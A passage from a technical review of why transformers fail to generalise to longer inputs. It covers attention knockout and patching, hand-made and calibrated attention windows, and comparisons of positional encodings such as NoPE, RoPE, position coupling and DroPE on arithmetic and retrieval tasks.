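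Models trained in the ordinary way had poor accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and those that broke the balance condition more did worse. Adding a training penalty that pushed models towards balance improved their accuracy on long strings. So attention did matter for length generalisation here, but a heat map would not have revealed the problem, because the cancellation depends on weights and value vectors together.

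This weakens the claim that correct attention patterns are necessary, if "correct" means one particular pattern. The 97% figure applies to training lengths, so the trained models show only that attention maps vary among models that work on short inputs. The proof, however, covers all lengths.

### Knockout and patching

*Attention knockout* tests whether a model uses an attention connection by blocking it. The researcher sets the attention logits from one group of tokens to another to minus infinity and measures the change in the output. The block usually covers several neighbouring layers, because the information could otherwise pass at the next layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) applied knockout to GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts that ask for a fact about a subject. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle-to-upper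 layers lowered the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60%. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) used knockout to identify which parts of the heat maps mattered in a small transformer trained on a symbolic reasoning task.

Knockout also changes the weights on tokens that were not blocked. Because the softmax weights must sum to one, blocking tokens with a combined weight of R multiplies every other weight in the row by 1/(1 − R), as *WISH* (2026) derives. In the four-token example from the start of this report, blocking the right token in the last row would multiply the other three weights by about 19, to a third each. The output may then get worse because of the extra weight on irrelevant tokens as well as the missing token. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers as a control. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*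 (2026) treats heads chosen by their attention as candidates until a knockout changes the output and a matching control does not.

*Activation patching* replaces part of a computation instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves an internal vector from one run, and inserts it at the same place in the other. For the successor task, the inputs could be two 20-digit numbers that differ only in the 14th digit, which the model needs at the seventh step. If inserting that digit's vector from the first run makes the model write the first run's answer in the second run, information about the digit passes through that point.

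The same idea works on attention weights. Replacing the broken seventh row with the correct one in the relevant heads, and changing nothing else, would test Duan and colleagues' explanation. If the digit becomes right, the attention was at fault, and if it stays wrong, something else must be broken too.

Kadem and Zheng note that when two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, although removing both does serious damage. A head may therefore matter even if removing it alone changes little. Passing a causal test also doesn't single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks small enough that every candidate explanation of their behaviour could be listed, and found that several different circuits and algorithms passed the same causal tests.

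Duan and colleagues neither cut nor patched connections in the model that failed, but trained new models with the attention window in place.

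## Controlled experiments that force attention onto the right tokens

Training a new model with the window is a different test from repairing the model that failed. Because the window is present from the first training step, it affects everything the network learns, including the feed-forward layers that do the arithmetic. If such a model adds 60-digit numbers correctly, then correct attention throughout training and testing is enough for length generalisation on that task. This does not show that the failed model would have recovered if only its attention had been corrected.

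### The model and the window

Duan and colleagues used a small encoder-decoder transformer with one encoder layer, six decoder layers, eight heads per layer and token vectors of 128 numbers. They tried other sizes and saw no significant difference among those that learned the tasks. They drew the training numbers at random from 0 to 2²⁰, about a million. Every character is a token, and short numbers get leading zeros. The model writes its answer in reverse, so 0123+0748 gives 1780. For each test length they sampled up to 10,000 numbers.

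For parity, the model writes a running answer from right to left. Given 1101, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. The final 1 is the answer, meaning the string has an odd number of ones.

The window is an attention bias with only two values. In the decoder's self-attention, the bias from output token i to output token j is

B_ij = 0 if 0 ≤ i − j ≤ w, and −∞ otherwise.

Duan and colleagues settled on w = 1, so in self-attention each output token can attend only to itself and the one before it. In cross-attention, the allowed cells follow the anti-diagonal and extend w cells to either side. At the seventh step of the 20-digit successor example, the model can attend to input digits 13, 14 and 15, and has to copy the 14th. The window applies to each layer separately, so six stacked layers can still pass along information from six output tokens back.

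A single attention window cannot cover both numbers in a sum, because the matching digits are far apart. Duan and colleagues therefore interleaved the operands, so that 0123+0748 becomes the pairs 00, 17, 24, 38, and the window slides two tokens at a time. Interleaving removes a good part of the difficulty even without the window, because the distance between matching digits no longer grows with the length of the numbers.

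Their last tool, *cyclic position indexing*, replaces position i with i mod T, the remainder after dividing by T, before the model computes its sine and cosine vectors. With T = 3, the positions run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, so position 59 becomes position 2, which occurs in every training example. Distant tokens can share a number, but the window already blocks attention to them, and any three neighbours still have different numbers. The exact period made little difference as long as it roughly matched the width of the window.

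### What the window achieved

The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent for addition and for multiplication by a single digit. It includes the calibration method, explained later in this section.

| Task | Model | 6 digits | 10 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sine and cosine vectors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Window, sine and cosine vectors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
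| | Window, cyclic indexing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Window, no positional encoding | 99.95 | 99.81 | 99.76 | 99.35 |
| | Calibration | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Multiplication | Sine and cosine vectors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Window, sine and cosine vectors | 100 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Window, cyclic indexing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Window, no positional encoding | 99.89 | 99.63 | 99.39 | 98.31 |
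| | Calibration | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On successor and parity, all three window models scored 100% at every length. The paper includes two versions of the window models' results table with the same figures, but one labels the last column 50 digits instead of 60. The multiplication model with no positional encoding narrowly misses the paper's 99% standard.

The slow decline in accuracy on longer inputs in the rows with no positional encoding is mostly an effect of exact-match scoring. If errors hit digits independently, 99.95% accuracy on six-digit sums means about one wrong digit in 12,000, and 99.35% on 60-digit sums means about one in 9,000. For multiplication, the same calculation gives two to four wrong digits in 10,000 at every length tested. These figures are rough, since 99.95% accuracy on 10,000 tests means only five failures. Still, the model seems to do each step about as well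 at the sixtieth digit as at the sixth.

This is what one would expect if the window works as intended. Each output digit in a sum depends on two input digits and a carry, and the carry can be worked out from the two input digits one place lower and the output digit already written there. If those two input digits are 4 and 5 and the output digit is 0, a carry must have come in, so one must go out. Training on six-digit sums covers every such case many times. Duan and colleagues describe the effect as reducing the input length to a constant window size. A 60-digit sum then requires only more steps of the same kind.

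Parity is the best control because it separates the effect of the window from that of the step-by-step output. Without a window, a model that wrote the running answer scored 29.23% on six digits and 0.29% on ten, and a model that gave only the final answer did little better than chance. With the window, the model that wrote the running answer was perfect, so the step-by-step format was not enough by itself. Duan and colleagues explain that, without an attention bias, each intermediate digit still depends on the whole input, so the model is subject to the limit on parity that Hahn proved in 2020. They did not test the window without step-by-step output, and could hardly have done so, because a single final answer depends on every bit.

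### Where the window failed

With sine and cosine vectors and ordinary position numbers, the window did not fix addition or multiplication. Multiplication accuracy fell to 6.0% at ten digits and 0.19% at fifteen. That is a drop by a factor of about 32, or 2^5, so each of the five extra digits was apparently right about half the time, compared with one in ten for guessing. The addition model did worse, with 0% accuracy at ten digits. If its first six digits were still right, each later digit was right at most about 15% of the time.

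So keeping attention inside a narrow window around the right tokens is not sufficient for length generalisation. It is still unclear whether enough weight on exactly the right tokens would have been sufficient, because the vectors could have misplaced weight inside the window or disrupted later computation.

There is some reason to suspect that heads put weight on the wrong tokens. In a sum, the open tokens include digits from neighbouring columns, and a head that attends to one of those would produce a plausible wrong digit. Singh and colleagues conclude from their copying task that absolute encodings tie a head's selection to the positions seen in training, and the same could happen on a small scale inside the window.

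The successor results point the other way. That model used the same position vectors and the same kind of attention window, which left three input digits visible when only the middle one had to be copied, and it was perfect at 60 digits. This took it much further past its training positions than the addition model was at ten digits, and its heads evidently still found the middle digit. But nine in ten numbers end in a digit other than 9, so their successors need no carry and every digit except the last is copied. Unfamiliar position vectors that leak into the values might do little harm to copying but a lot to addition.

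One way to settle the question would be to mask all but one token for each cross-attention head, with one head for each operand's digit and others for the next lower column. The softmax would then give that token a weight of exactly 1, whatever the position vectors were. If addition still failed at ten digits, the cause would be how the network uses the information after attention retrieves it.

Cyclic indexing fixed both tasks, but this doesn't show why they had failed. With the window already in place, the encoding could still make the difference between 0% and 100%, so its role went beyond selecting the right neighbourhood. The table supports a more limited conclusion than the one Duan and colleagues draw. It shows that the window was necessary for their success on every task, but that on two of the four it worked only when the position signal was absent or stayed within the range covered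 in training.

### Attention bias calibration

Attention bias calibration, which replaces the hand-made window with a pattern taken from a trained model, runs as follows.

1. Train an ordinary transformer on short inputs until it is nearly perfect at those lengths.
2. Run it on a random sample of the training inputs and record the attention matrix of each head in the last decoder layer. Average each head's matrices over the sample. Duan and colleagues call the entries attention weights, but their formula is the raw product of query and key, before the softmax.
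3. Average the entries along each line of the matrix, which gives one number per line. The method searches diagonals, anti-diagonals and columns.
4. Subtract the largest of these numbers from all of them, so that the strongest line scores 0 and the others are negative.
5. Set a line to minus infinity unless it stands more than two standard deviations above the average line.
6. Extend the surviving lines across a larger matrix and set every other cell to minus infinity. Where lines from different directions cross, keep the larger value. If no line survives for a head, set its whole matrix to 0, which leaves that head free.
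7. Train a new model on the same short inputs, adding each head's matrix to its logits in every decoder layer.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model writes three output digits from three input digits, in reverse order, and one head has these average scores:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **Step 2** | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Step 3** | 4 | 2 | 0 |

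For brevity, this example uses only the anti-diagonals. The long one, from top right to bottom left, holds 6, 5 and 4 and averages 5. The line below it holds 4 and 2 and averages 3. The line above it averages 1, and the other two corners are 0. Subtracting the largest average, 5, leaves 0 for the long line, −2 for the line below it, −4 for the line above it and −5 for the corners.

The two-standard-deviation rule cannot work on a matrix this small, since among five numbers none can lie more than two standard deviations above their mean. Duan and colleagues allow a softer threshold where patterns are less clear, so suppose the cut falls at −3. Two lines survive, and the extended matrix for five digits is:

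| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |
| **Step 2** | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −2 |
| **Step 3** | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −2 | −∞ |
| **Step 4** | −∞ | 0 | −2 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **Step 5** | 0 | −2 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

At step 3 the new model can attend only to input digits 3 and 4. If its queries and keys give the two digits equal scores, the bias puts about 88% of the weight on digit 3 and about 12% on digit 4. The model can still learn to shift weight between them, for example to check for a carry.

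The method achieved near-perfect results, including 100% on successor, with the operands in their natural order, which addresses the objection that interleaving made the problem easy. Retraining took 1% to 10% as long as training the first model, which suggests that finding the attention pattern is the slow part of learning these tasks.

Calibration still requires some prior knowledge. In the example, step 1 attends to the third of three digits. The scores are the same whether the rule is "attend to the third digit" or "attend to the last digit". Because Duan and colleagues padded their training numbers to a fixed length, the short inputs fit both rules. The algorithm picks "last" by lining up the top right corners of the small and large matrices. For diagonals it lines up the top left corners. The researchers specified both alignments, which are right for these tasks.

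As with parity, Duan and colleagues could not get a short-length model to work on multiplying two long numbers or on nested ListOps, a benchmark of expressions such as "the largest of 2, 9 and the smallest of 4 and 7", so they had no model to calibrate from. With a hand-made window, they solved ListOps only in a simplified form with a single operator and no nesting. They think the harder tasks require the model to combine several simple patterns, which might take a much larger network.

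### A mask is also a position signal

The main objection to these experiments, raised earlier, is that the window itself carries position. In self-attention, the window is a T5 bias fixed at 0 for distances 0 and 1 and at minus infinity for every other distance. The cross-attention window for the successor task is centred on input token n − i + 1, where n is the length of the input, so it also conveys where the input ends, which neither RoPE nor ALiBi does. A model with this window has more exact information about position than most models with a positional encoding, and that information is chosen to fit the task.

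Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, had already proved that a mask can replace positional encodings. They studied encoder-decoder models with no positional encodings, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and output step t draws only on the first t input tokens. Such a model can track each symbol's share of the tokens so far. The newest symbol is the one whose share has just risen, so the model can read its input in order. Under idealised assumptions (unlimited numerical precision, and attention that picks only the top-scoring tokens), these models can compute everything that models with positional encodings can.

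Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained small models to copy sentences of 5 to 12 words and tested them on up to 30. The model with only a mask did better on longer sentences, though it too got worse at the longest lengths. The model with absolute position vectors never produced more than 12 words, because in training the thirteenth token had always been the end marker. A model could make this error without attending to the wrong word. Bhattamishra and colleagues do not recommend replacing encodings with masks, and they attribute any difference in performance to how the two kinds of model learn.

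Duan and colleagues partly concede the point. They call encodings and attention biases two sides of the same coin, and note that nearly all biases rely on position, though they exempt their own. Their comparison of calibration with the relative encoding of Shaw and colleagues undercuts the exemption. In that encoding the logit is

e_ij = q_i · (k_j + a_{j−i}) / √d,

where q_i and k_j are the query and key and a_{j−i} is a learned vector for the distance. Multiplying out gives a content term plus a position term, q_i · a_{j−i}. Calibration has a content term plus a constant d_{j−i} for each diagonal. The constant comes from a trained model's attention instead of from gradient descent, and it cannot vary with the query. Calibration also covers lines that no distance-based encoding can express: along an anti-diagonal i + j is constant, and along a column only j is. A column is an absolute position.

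The objection doesn't weaken the evidence for sufficiency, because the models generalised with the right attention pattern, whatever we call the mechanism that produced it. Duan and colleagues replaced a position signal that the model had to learn to use with one that selects tokens directly, and the replacement worked better. Other designs, including *Position Coupling* (2024), steer attention through the encoding with similar results. *Attention Bias as an Inductive Bias*, a restatement of the 2023 study, words the claim in a way that fits the objection better. It attributes the ordinary transformer's failure to inadequate inductive bias (built-in assumptions that favour one rule over others that fit the same data) and presents the mask as a way to enforce the needed bias.

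The comparison with other encodings is also weaker evidence against them than their zero scores suggest. ALiBi scored 1.3% on six-digit successor problems and 0% on six-digit addition, and on every task it fell to almost nothing beyond three or four digits. It never learned the tasks, so its scores at 60 digits don't measure how well it extrapolates. RoPE learned addition at a reasonable speed only when token vectors had 512 dimensions instead of 128. The one relative encoding that did generalise to longer numbers scored 97.2% at 15 digits and 21.3% at 20, but in another group's encoder-only model. No baseline combined its own encoding with interleaved operands, so this study doesn't show how far an ordinary encoding would get if the matching digits stood side by side.

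### Masks in sorting and logic

The idea of improving length generalisation by correcting attention predates the 2023 study. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to sort lists of up to eight whole numbers by repeatedly picking the smallest one left. Accuracy was high on lists of eight numbers but under 10% on lists of a hundred. Attention in the last decoder layer was sharply focused for the first few steps but diffuse after the eighth, and the model often wrote the same number several times.

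Changes to the architecture, such as a different scoring function and binary input, raised accuracy at length eight from 93% to 99%, but performance still dropped steeply on longer lists. Adding a mask that is updated after each step fixed this. The model outputs a pointer to the number it has just chosen, and a small convolutional network uses the pointer to update the mask so that the next step ignores that number. With the mask, the model sorted lists of 25, 50, 75 and 100 without error. Yan and colleagues got similar results for merging sorted lists and for finding shortest paths and minimum spanning trees in graphs of up to 100 nodes, after training on eight.

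Unlike the window, this mask only records which numbers the model has already used in sorting, without indicating which comes next. Nor does it shrink the problem to a fixed size, since at the first step of a 100-number sort the head has to find the smallest of all 100 numbers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the mask helped because the network no longer had to remember its progress, which let it learn larger logits and so sharper attention. The convolution does use position, because it exchanges information between neighbouring places in the list. When they instead updated the mask using a transformer with positional encodings, it often failed on positions it had not seen.

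They also report that supervising the mask during training made the model worse at sorting long lists, because it overfitted to the mask. Training a model on the right pattern at short lengths therefore does not guarantee that it will produce the right pattern at long ones. The hand-made window avoids this problem because it also imposes the pattern at test time.

Sorting does not always need a task-specific mask to generalise across lengths. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), models with two layers, one head per layer, a causal mask and no positional encoding learned two methods of sorting 16 numbers, one of which also worked at other lengths. The paper calls the absence of positional encodings a necessary condition for length generalisation on algorithmic tasks, because a model that encodes absolute position cannot generalise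 to longer sequences. Duan and colleagues' successor model is a counterexample. It used absolute sine and cosine vectors and was perfect at 60 digits once it had a window.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of forced attention in *Making Transformers Logical*, citing the 2023 masks as a precedent. They used a softer mask, adding log σ(M) to the logits, where M is a matrix that initially matches the structure of the task and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This adds a penalty that training can adjust. They trained on some cases of a logical rule and tested on held-back cases. On two-bit parity, an ordinary transformer got every training case right and every held-back case wrong, but with the mask it got them all right. On a task with three-way cyclic interactions, the mask raised accuracy from 4% to 99%. On another task, with continuous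 outputs, it cut the error on held-back cases by about two thirds, but that error was still far above the error on training cases.

Ma and colleagues also tried initialising the query and key matrices so that attention started out in the same pattern, but training mostly erased it. On two-bit parity, this version got none of the held-back cases right, like the ordinary model. A correct pattern evidently helps much less if it is present only at the start of training than if it persists.

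Their arithmetic experiments tested learning from limited training data. For addition of two three-digit numbers, training on 0.4% of the million possible pairs gave whole-answer accuracy on the rest of 60% with the mask and 1% without it, though the masked figure varied widely between training runs. For multiplication, training on 3% of the pairs gave 78% with the mask and 7% without it. Every input number had exactly three digits, so the experiments show that the right attention pattern helps a transformer find the rule behind its training examples, but they don't test whether the rule then holds on longer numbers.

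## Controlled experiments that remove or redesign the positional encoding

Duan and colleagues set the attention pattern by hand and treated the encoding as secondary. Other researchers have instead trained models with different encodings, or with none, and let attention adjust.

### The benchmark that NoPE won

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five versions of one decoder-only transformer, four with different positional encodings (sine and cosine vectors, RoPE, ALiBi and the T5 bias) and one with none (NoPE). They left out learned position vectors, which do not exist for positions past the training length. Each model had 12 layers and about 107 million weights. They trained it from scratch on one task at a time, with 100,000 examples and three random seeds for each combination of version and task.

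Two of the ten tasks were copying and reversing strings. Six were mathematical or logical: addition, evaluating polynomials, sorting, summing digits modulo 10, parity, and LEGO, a puzzle that chains assignments such as a = −1, b = −a. The last two were SCAN and PCFG, existing datasets with their own splits into short and long examples. In SCAN, the model turns commands like "jump twice and run left" into a list of actions, and in PCFG it follows string-editing instructions. On the other eight tasks, the models trained on lengths up to 20 and were tested on lengths up to 40.

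Most models were nearly perfect at training lengths, so they differed clearly only on longer inputs. Averaged over the tasks, NoPE (no positional encoding) ranked first and the T5 bias second. ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and sinusoidal encodings did worst.

Ranks do not measure how much better one method is than another. The gain on addition was small in absolute terms, since Zhou and colleagues put generalisation on the benchmark at 1.125 times the training length.

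Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three language models with 1.3 billion weights on source code, using contexts of 1,024 tokens. The table gives their perplexity (lower is better) on files of 1,750 to 2,000 tokens.

| Context length | NoPE | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| 1,400 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 248.7 |
| 1,600 | 4.58 | 4.11 | 2,054 |

RoPE was slightly ahead at the training length and useless at 1,400 tokens. NoPE held up better but had begun to fail by 1,600.

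To find out what NoPE had learned, Kazemnejad and colleagues gave pairs of models the same SCAN inputs and measured how far apart their attention weights were. NoPE's heads most resembled those of the T5 bias and least resembled those of RoPE and the sine and cosine vectors. The measure is lenient because it uses only the closest pair of heads in each layer, out of 144 possible pairs when each model has 12 heads per layer.

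A second measurement supports the same conclusion. It tracked how far back attention reached in models trained to add with a scratchpad. With NoPE and the T5 bias, the two methods that generalised best, attention clustered both near the current token and far back towards the original input. ALiBi favoured nearby tokens, while RoPE and the sine and cosine vectors spread attention more evenly.

### How a model gets position from the mask

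Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof that a NoPE model can recover position is a set of weights that does the job. It works as follows.

1. Every token's vector has a 1 in its first entry. The start-of-sequence token also has a 1 in its second entry, where all other tokens have a 0.
2. The keys in one head read only the first entry, so they are all identical, and the softmax gives every visible token the same weight. At position t the mask leaves t tokens visible, so each gets 1/t.
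3. The values read only the second entry. The start token passes on a 1 and every other token a 0, so the head's output at position t is 1/t.
4. The feed-forward network converts 1/t into t and stores it in the third entry.
5. In the next layer, the query at position t contains the pair (1, −t) and the key at position i contains (i, 1). Their dot product is i − t, which adds to the score from the tokens' content.

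The last step produces a penalty proportional to distance, like ALiBi with a slope of 1. The feed-forward network could store a different function of t, which would give a different relative encoding.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that they keep working on longer inputs. The values for neighbouring tokens also get closer together later in the sequence. The fourth and fifth tokens receive 1/4 and 1/5, which differ by 0.05, but the values for the 400th and 401st differ by only about 0.000006. A feed-forward network trained on 20 positions was never trained to turn 1/35 into 35.

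A model without positional encodings (NoPE) needs the start token as a reference point for position. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that if every token in a sequence is the same, a NoPE model attends uniformly in every layer and gives the same output at every position.

A transformer without positional encodings also needs a second layer to distinguish token order. In a one-layer model, the head computes its weights from vectors that contain no position, so the last token gives the same output for A B C as for B A C. In a two-layer model, the first layer mixes each token with those before it. The vector for A then includes information about B in B A C but not in A B C, so the second layer receives different vectors. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive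 Transformers?*, presents this as an old result that later researchers rediscovered. *Position Coupling* calculates that a one-layer NoPE model can reach an exact-match accuracy of at most 6.2% on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums, because it cannot distinguish sums that have the same digits in a different order.

Evidence that transformer language models can work without positional encodings goes back at least to *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (Irie, Zeyer and colleagues, 2019), which trained word-level models for speech recognition with and without sinusoidal encodings. The models without them predicted text slightly better, with test perplexities of 63.4 against 66.1 at 12 layers and 56.8 against 57.7 at 42 layers. In the 24-layer model with the encodings, first-layer heads attended to the last two or three words. Without them, the first layer attended mostly to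 the current word, but the later layers behaved much alike in both models.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) estimated each token's absolute position from the internal vectors of a causal model trained without positional encodings. They could not do this for encoders trained to fill in hidden words, which have no causal mask. Contrary to the 2019 result, their models without encodings always had slightly worse perplexity than those with them. Neither comparison used inputs longer than those in training.

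Some position information appears even without training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the same kind of estimate for a causal transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and the estimates improved with more layers. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the information to the similarity of nearby tokens' vectors. Averaging would make these vectors similar, since the 50th and 51st tokens average over almost the same set.

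### Giving matching digits the same position

Several groups got much further on arithmetic than the NoPE benchmark by redesigning the encoding around the task. *Position Coupling* gives digits of the same place value the same position number. Its example is 653 + 49 = 702, with leading zeros added and the answer written in reverse.

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
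| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

To write the units digit at the equals sign, the model needs the 3 and the 9, which are five places and one place back in ordinary positions. For the next digit it needs the 5 and the 4, which are seven and three places back. These distances change at every step, and the distance to the first number's digits also grows with the length of the numbers. For 30-digit numbers, the first number's units digit is 32 places back from the equals sign instead of five.

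With coupled positions, the digits to add are always numbered one below the current token. For example, at the equals sign, numbered 9, the model needs the digits numbered 8, and at the 2, numbered 8, it needs the digits numbered 7. The tokens that determine the carry have the same number as the current token. These offsets are therefore the same for numbers of any length.

The starting number, 6 in this example, is random during training, so every position vector up to a chosen maximum gets trained even though the sums are short. One-layer models trained on up to 10 digits kept a median exact-match accuracy above 95% up to 70 digits. Training on up to 20 digits extended this to 135 digits, and training on up to 30 extended it to 200, the longest length tested. Models with index hints got no further than 50 digits, and NoPE models did not generalise well.

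Another baseline used ordinary consecutive positions with a random start instead of the coupling. This also trained the later position vectors, but the model still failed on longer sums. Training those vectors was therefore not enough, and the alignment between digits also mattered.

The attention maps fit this account. In a one-layer, two-head model trained on additions of up to five digits and run on six-digit additions, one head attended to the two digits to be added and the other to the three tokens that determine the carry. This pattern closely matches the attention in a hand-built model that *Position Coupling* proves can add very long numbers.

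McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently reached a similar design, called Abacus embeddings. They write each number with its lowest digit first and count positions from the start of that number, so 653+49=702 becomes 356+94=207, with positions 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3. The digits to add for the next output digit are then always at the position one above the current token's. As in the earlier design, the count starts at a random point during training. After training on up to 20 digits, 16-layer models reached 92.9% average accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Feeding the input into every layer again and reusing the same layers several times raised this to 99.1%.

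In their sorting experiments, Abacus embeddings did better than FIRE, the learned function of distance mentioned earlier, on longer numbers but worse on longer lists. The models trained on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings scored 69% and FIRE scored 55%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, Abacus embeddings scored 10% and FIRE scored 21%. Abacus numbering lines up digits within numbers but doesn't encode where a number stands in the list. When both the list and the numbers grew to 30, the two encodings scored below 5%, both separately and combined.

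*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) kept the offset between matching digits constant by padding both numbers on the left to the same fixed width. If that width is 50, matching digits are always 51 tokens apart, so a model with a relative encoding has to learn only that offset and a few neighbouring ones for the carries. The model is encoder-only and produces all the digits of the answer at once, so it has no causal mask from which to infer position. After training on numbers of up to five digits, it could add numbers of nearly 50 digits, though its accuracy fluctuated and declined with length. With absolute position vectors, accuracy dropped sharply at six digits.

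This test is easier than it sounds for two reasons. Padding gives a 40-digit sum as many tokens as a five-digit sum, so the inputs did not get longer when the numbers did. Sabbaghi and colleagues also chose the best version of each model using a small validation set that contained longer numbers. Accuracy fell abruptly at 50 digits, where no padding was left.

They then placed up to 20 random tokens before, between and after the two numbers, so that the distance between matching digits varied. To compensate, they assigned the relative vectors by place value instead of by distance in the sequence, which is close to position coupling, and the model did as well as before.

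Multiplication needs more than a relative encoding, because every digit of the shorter number affects the whole answer and no single offset between tokens is right. Sabbaghi and colleagues gave each digit of the shorter number a fixed vector that was the same for every token attending to it. Trained on three-digit numbers times numbers of up to five digits, this model kept 90% of its original accuracy when the longer number had 16 digits, while a model with the relative encoding alone failed.

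They also tried to teach the alignment through data, by adding zeros to the right of both numbers so that short sums occupied later positions. A model with absolute position vectors got over 99.9% of these shifted sums right but, as with the random starting positions, still failed on sums with more non-zero digits.

### Data formats and random seeds

Zhou and colleagues found that FIRE was the best encoding for addition. FIRE's score depends on the distance between two tokens relative to the current token's position, both on a logarithmic scale, so the same score can represent a longer distance in a longer input. A fixed table of distances cannot do this. The 100-digit result described earlier came from FIRE, while the best runs with NoPE (no positional encoding), RoPE or KerpleLog (a penalty that grows with the logarithm of distance) became visibly less accurate beyond 60 digits. The 2023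 benchmark found that NoPE worked best, but FIRE was not among its five options, so the two results conflict only over whether NoPE beats explicit encodings in general.

The ranking also depends on the data format. All four methods did better when the digits were reversed, and FIRE with ordinary digit order matched RoPE with reversed order. Random spaces between the digits helped RoPE and KerpleLog a little but hurt NoPE and FIRE. Randomised positions helped FIRE and hurt KerpleLog. In *Position Coupling*, one-layer models needed both zero-padding and reversed digits to be nearly perfect, whereas six-layer models did slightly better without them.

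Even with the encoding and format fixed, results varied by chance. Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and were perfect at training lengths. On longer sums, according to McLeish and colleagues, accuracy ranged from near perfect at 100 digits in the best case to 0% at 90 digits in the worst. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect, although some starting weights gave good results whatever the order. A larger model did not noticeably reduce the variation.

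Longer training sums helped more than proportionally:

| Longest training sum | Longest sum handled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 2.5 |

The encoding therefore does not determine the result, because identical models with the same encoding can learn either a rule that extends to longer sums or one that does not. The training loss does not show which rule a model has learned. This variation between runs also makes scores from different papers hard to compare, since Zhou and colleagues report the best of ten runs, *Position Coupling* the median of eight, and McLeish and colleagues the mean of three.

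### Dropping the encoding after training

By 2025, explicit positional encodings seemed to help language models mainly in training. Gelberg and colleagues found that RoPE models fitted text better than NoPE models throughout training, and they attribute this to how quickly attention patterns form. All token vectors are similar at the start of training, so a NoPE head spreads its weight almost evenly and gets only a weak signal about how to change. In their measurements, the gradients towards attending to the current token and towards attending to the previous one were larger with RoPE in every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

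Gelberg and colleagues therefore used RoPE for only part of training, a method they call DroPE. They trained a half-billion-parameter language model on 14 billion tokens, then removed RoPE from every layer and trained on 2 billion more at the original context length. The final model had the same perplexity as one that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens. They then tested retrieval with tasks that require finding facts hidden in a text twice as long as the training context. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials that succeeded.

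| Model | Several keys, one fact each | One key among many | One key, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoPE with YaRN rescaling | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| RoPE with NTK rescaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RNoPE-SWA | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

RNoPE-SWA, like other recent designs such as SWAN-GPT, uses RoPE in some layers and no encoding in others. In this test it did worse than NoPE on all three tasks. The result comes from one small model trained by the inventors of a competing method, so it is weak evidence of how such designs perform at full scale.

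The method also worked on existing models. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM had been trained on 600 billion tokens in contexts of 2,048 tokens. After Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE and continued training, it regained over 95% of its original benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, it scored 75%, compared with 48% for the original model with YaRN and 0% without YaRN. Some of that gain may come from a normalisation step for queries and keys, which they added to keep training stable. They continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without RoPE for 20 billion tokens, or 0.5% of its original training. Its average score on three long-text tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1, while the better of two rescaling methods reached 21.9.

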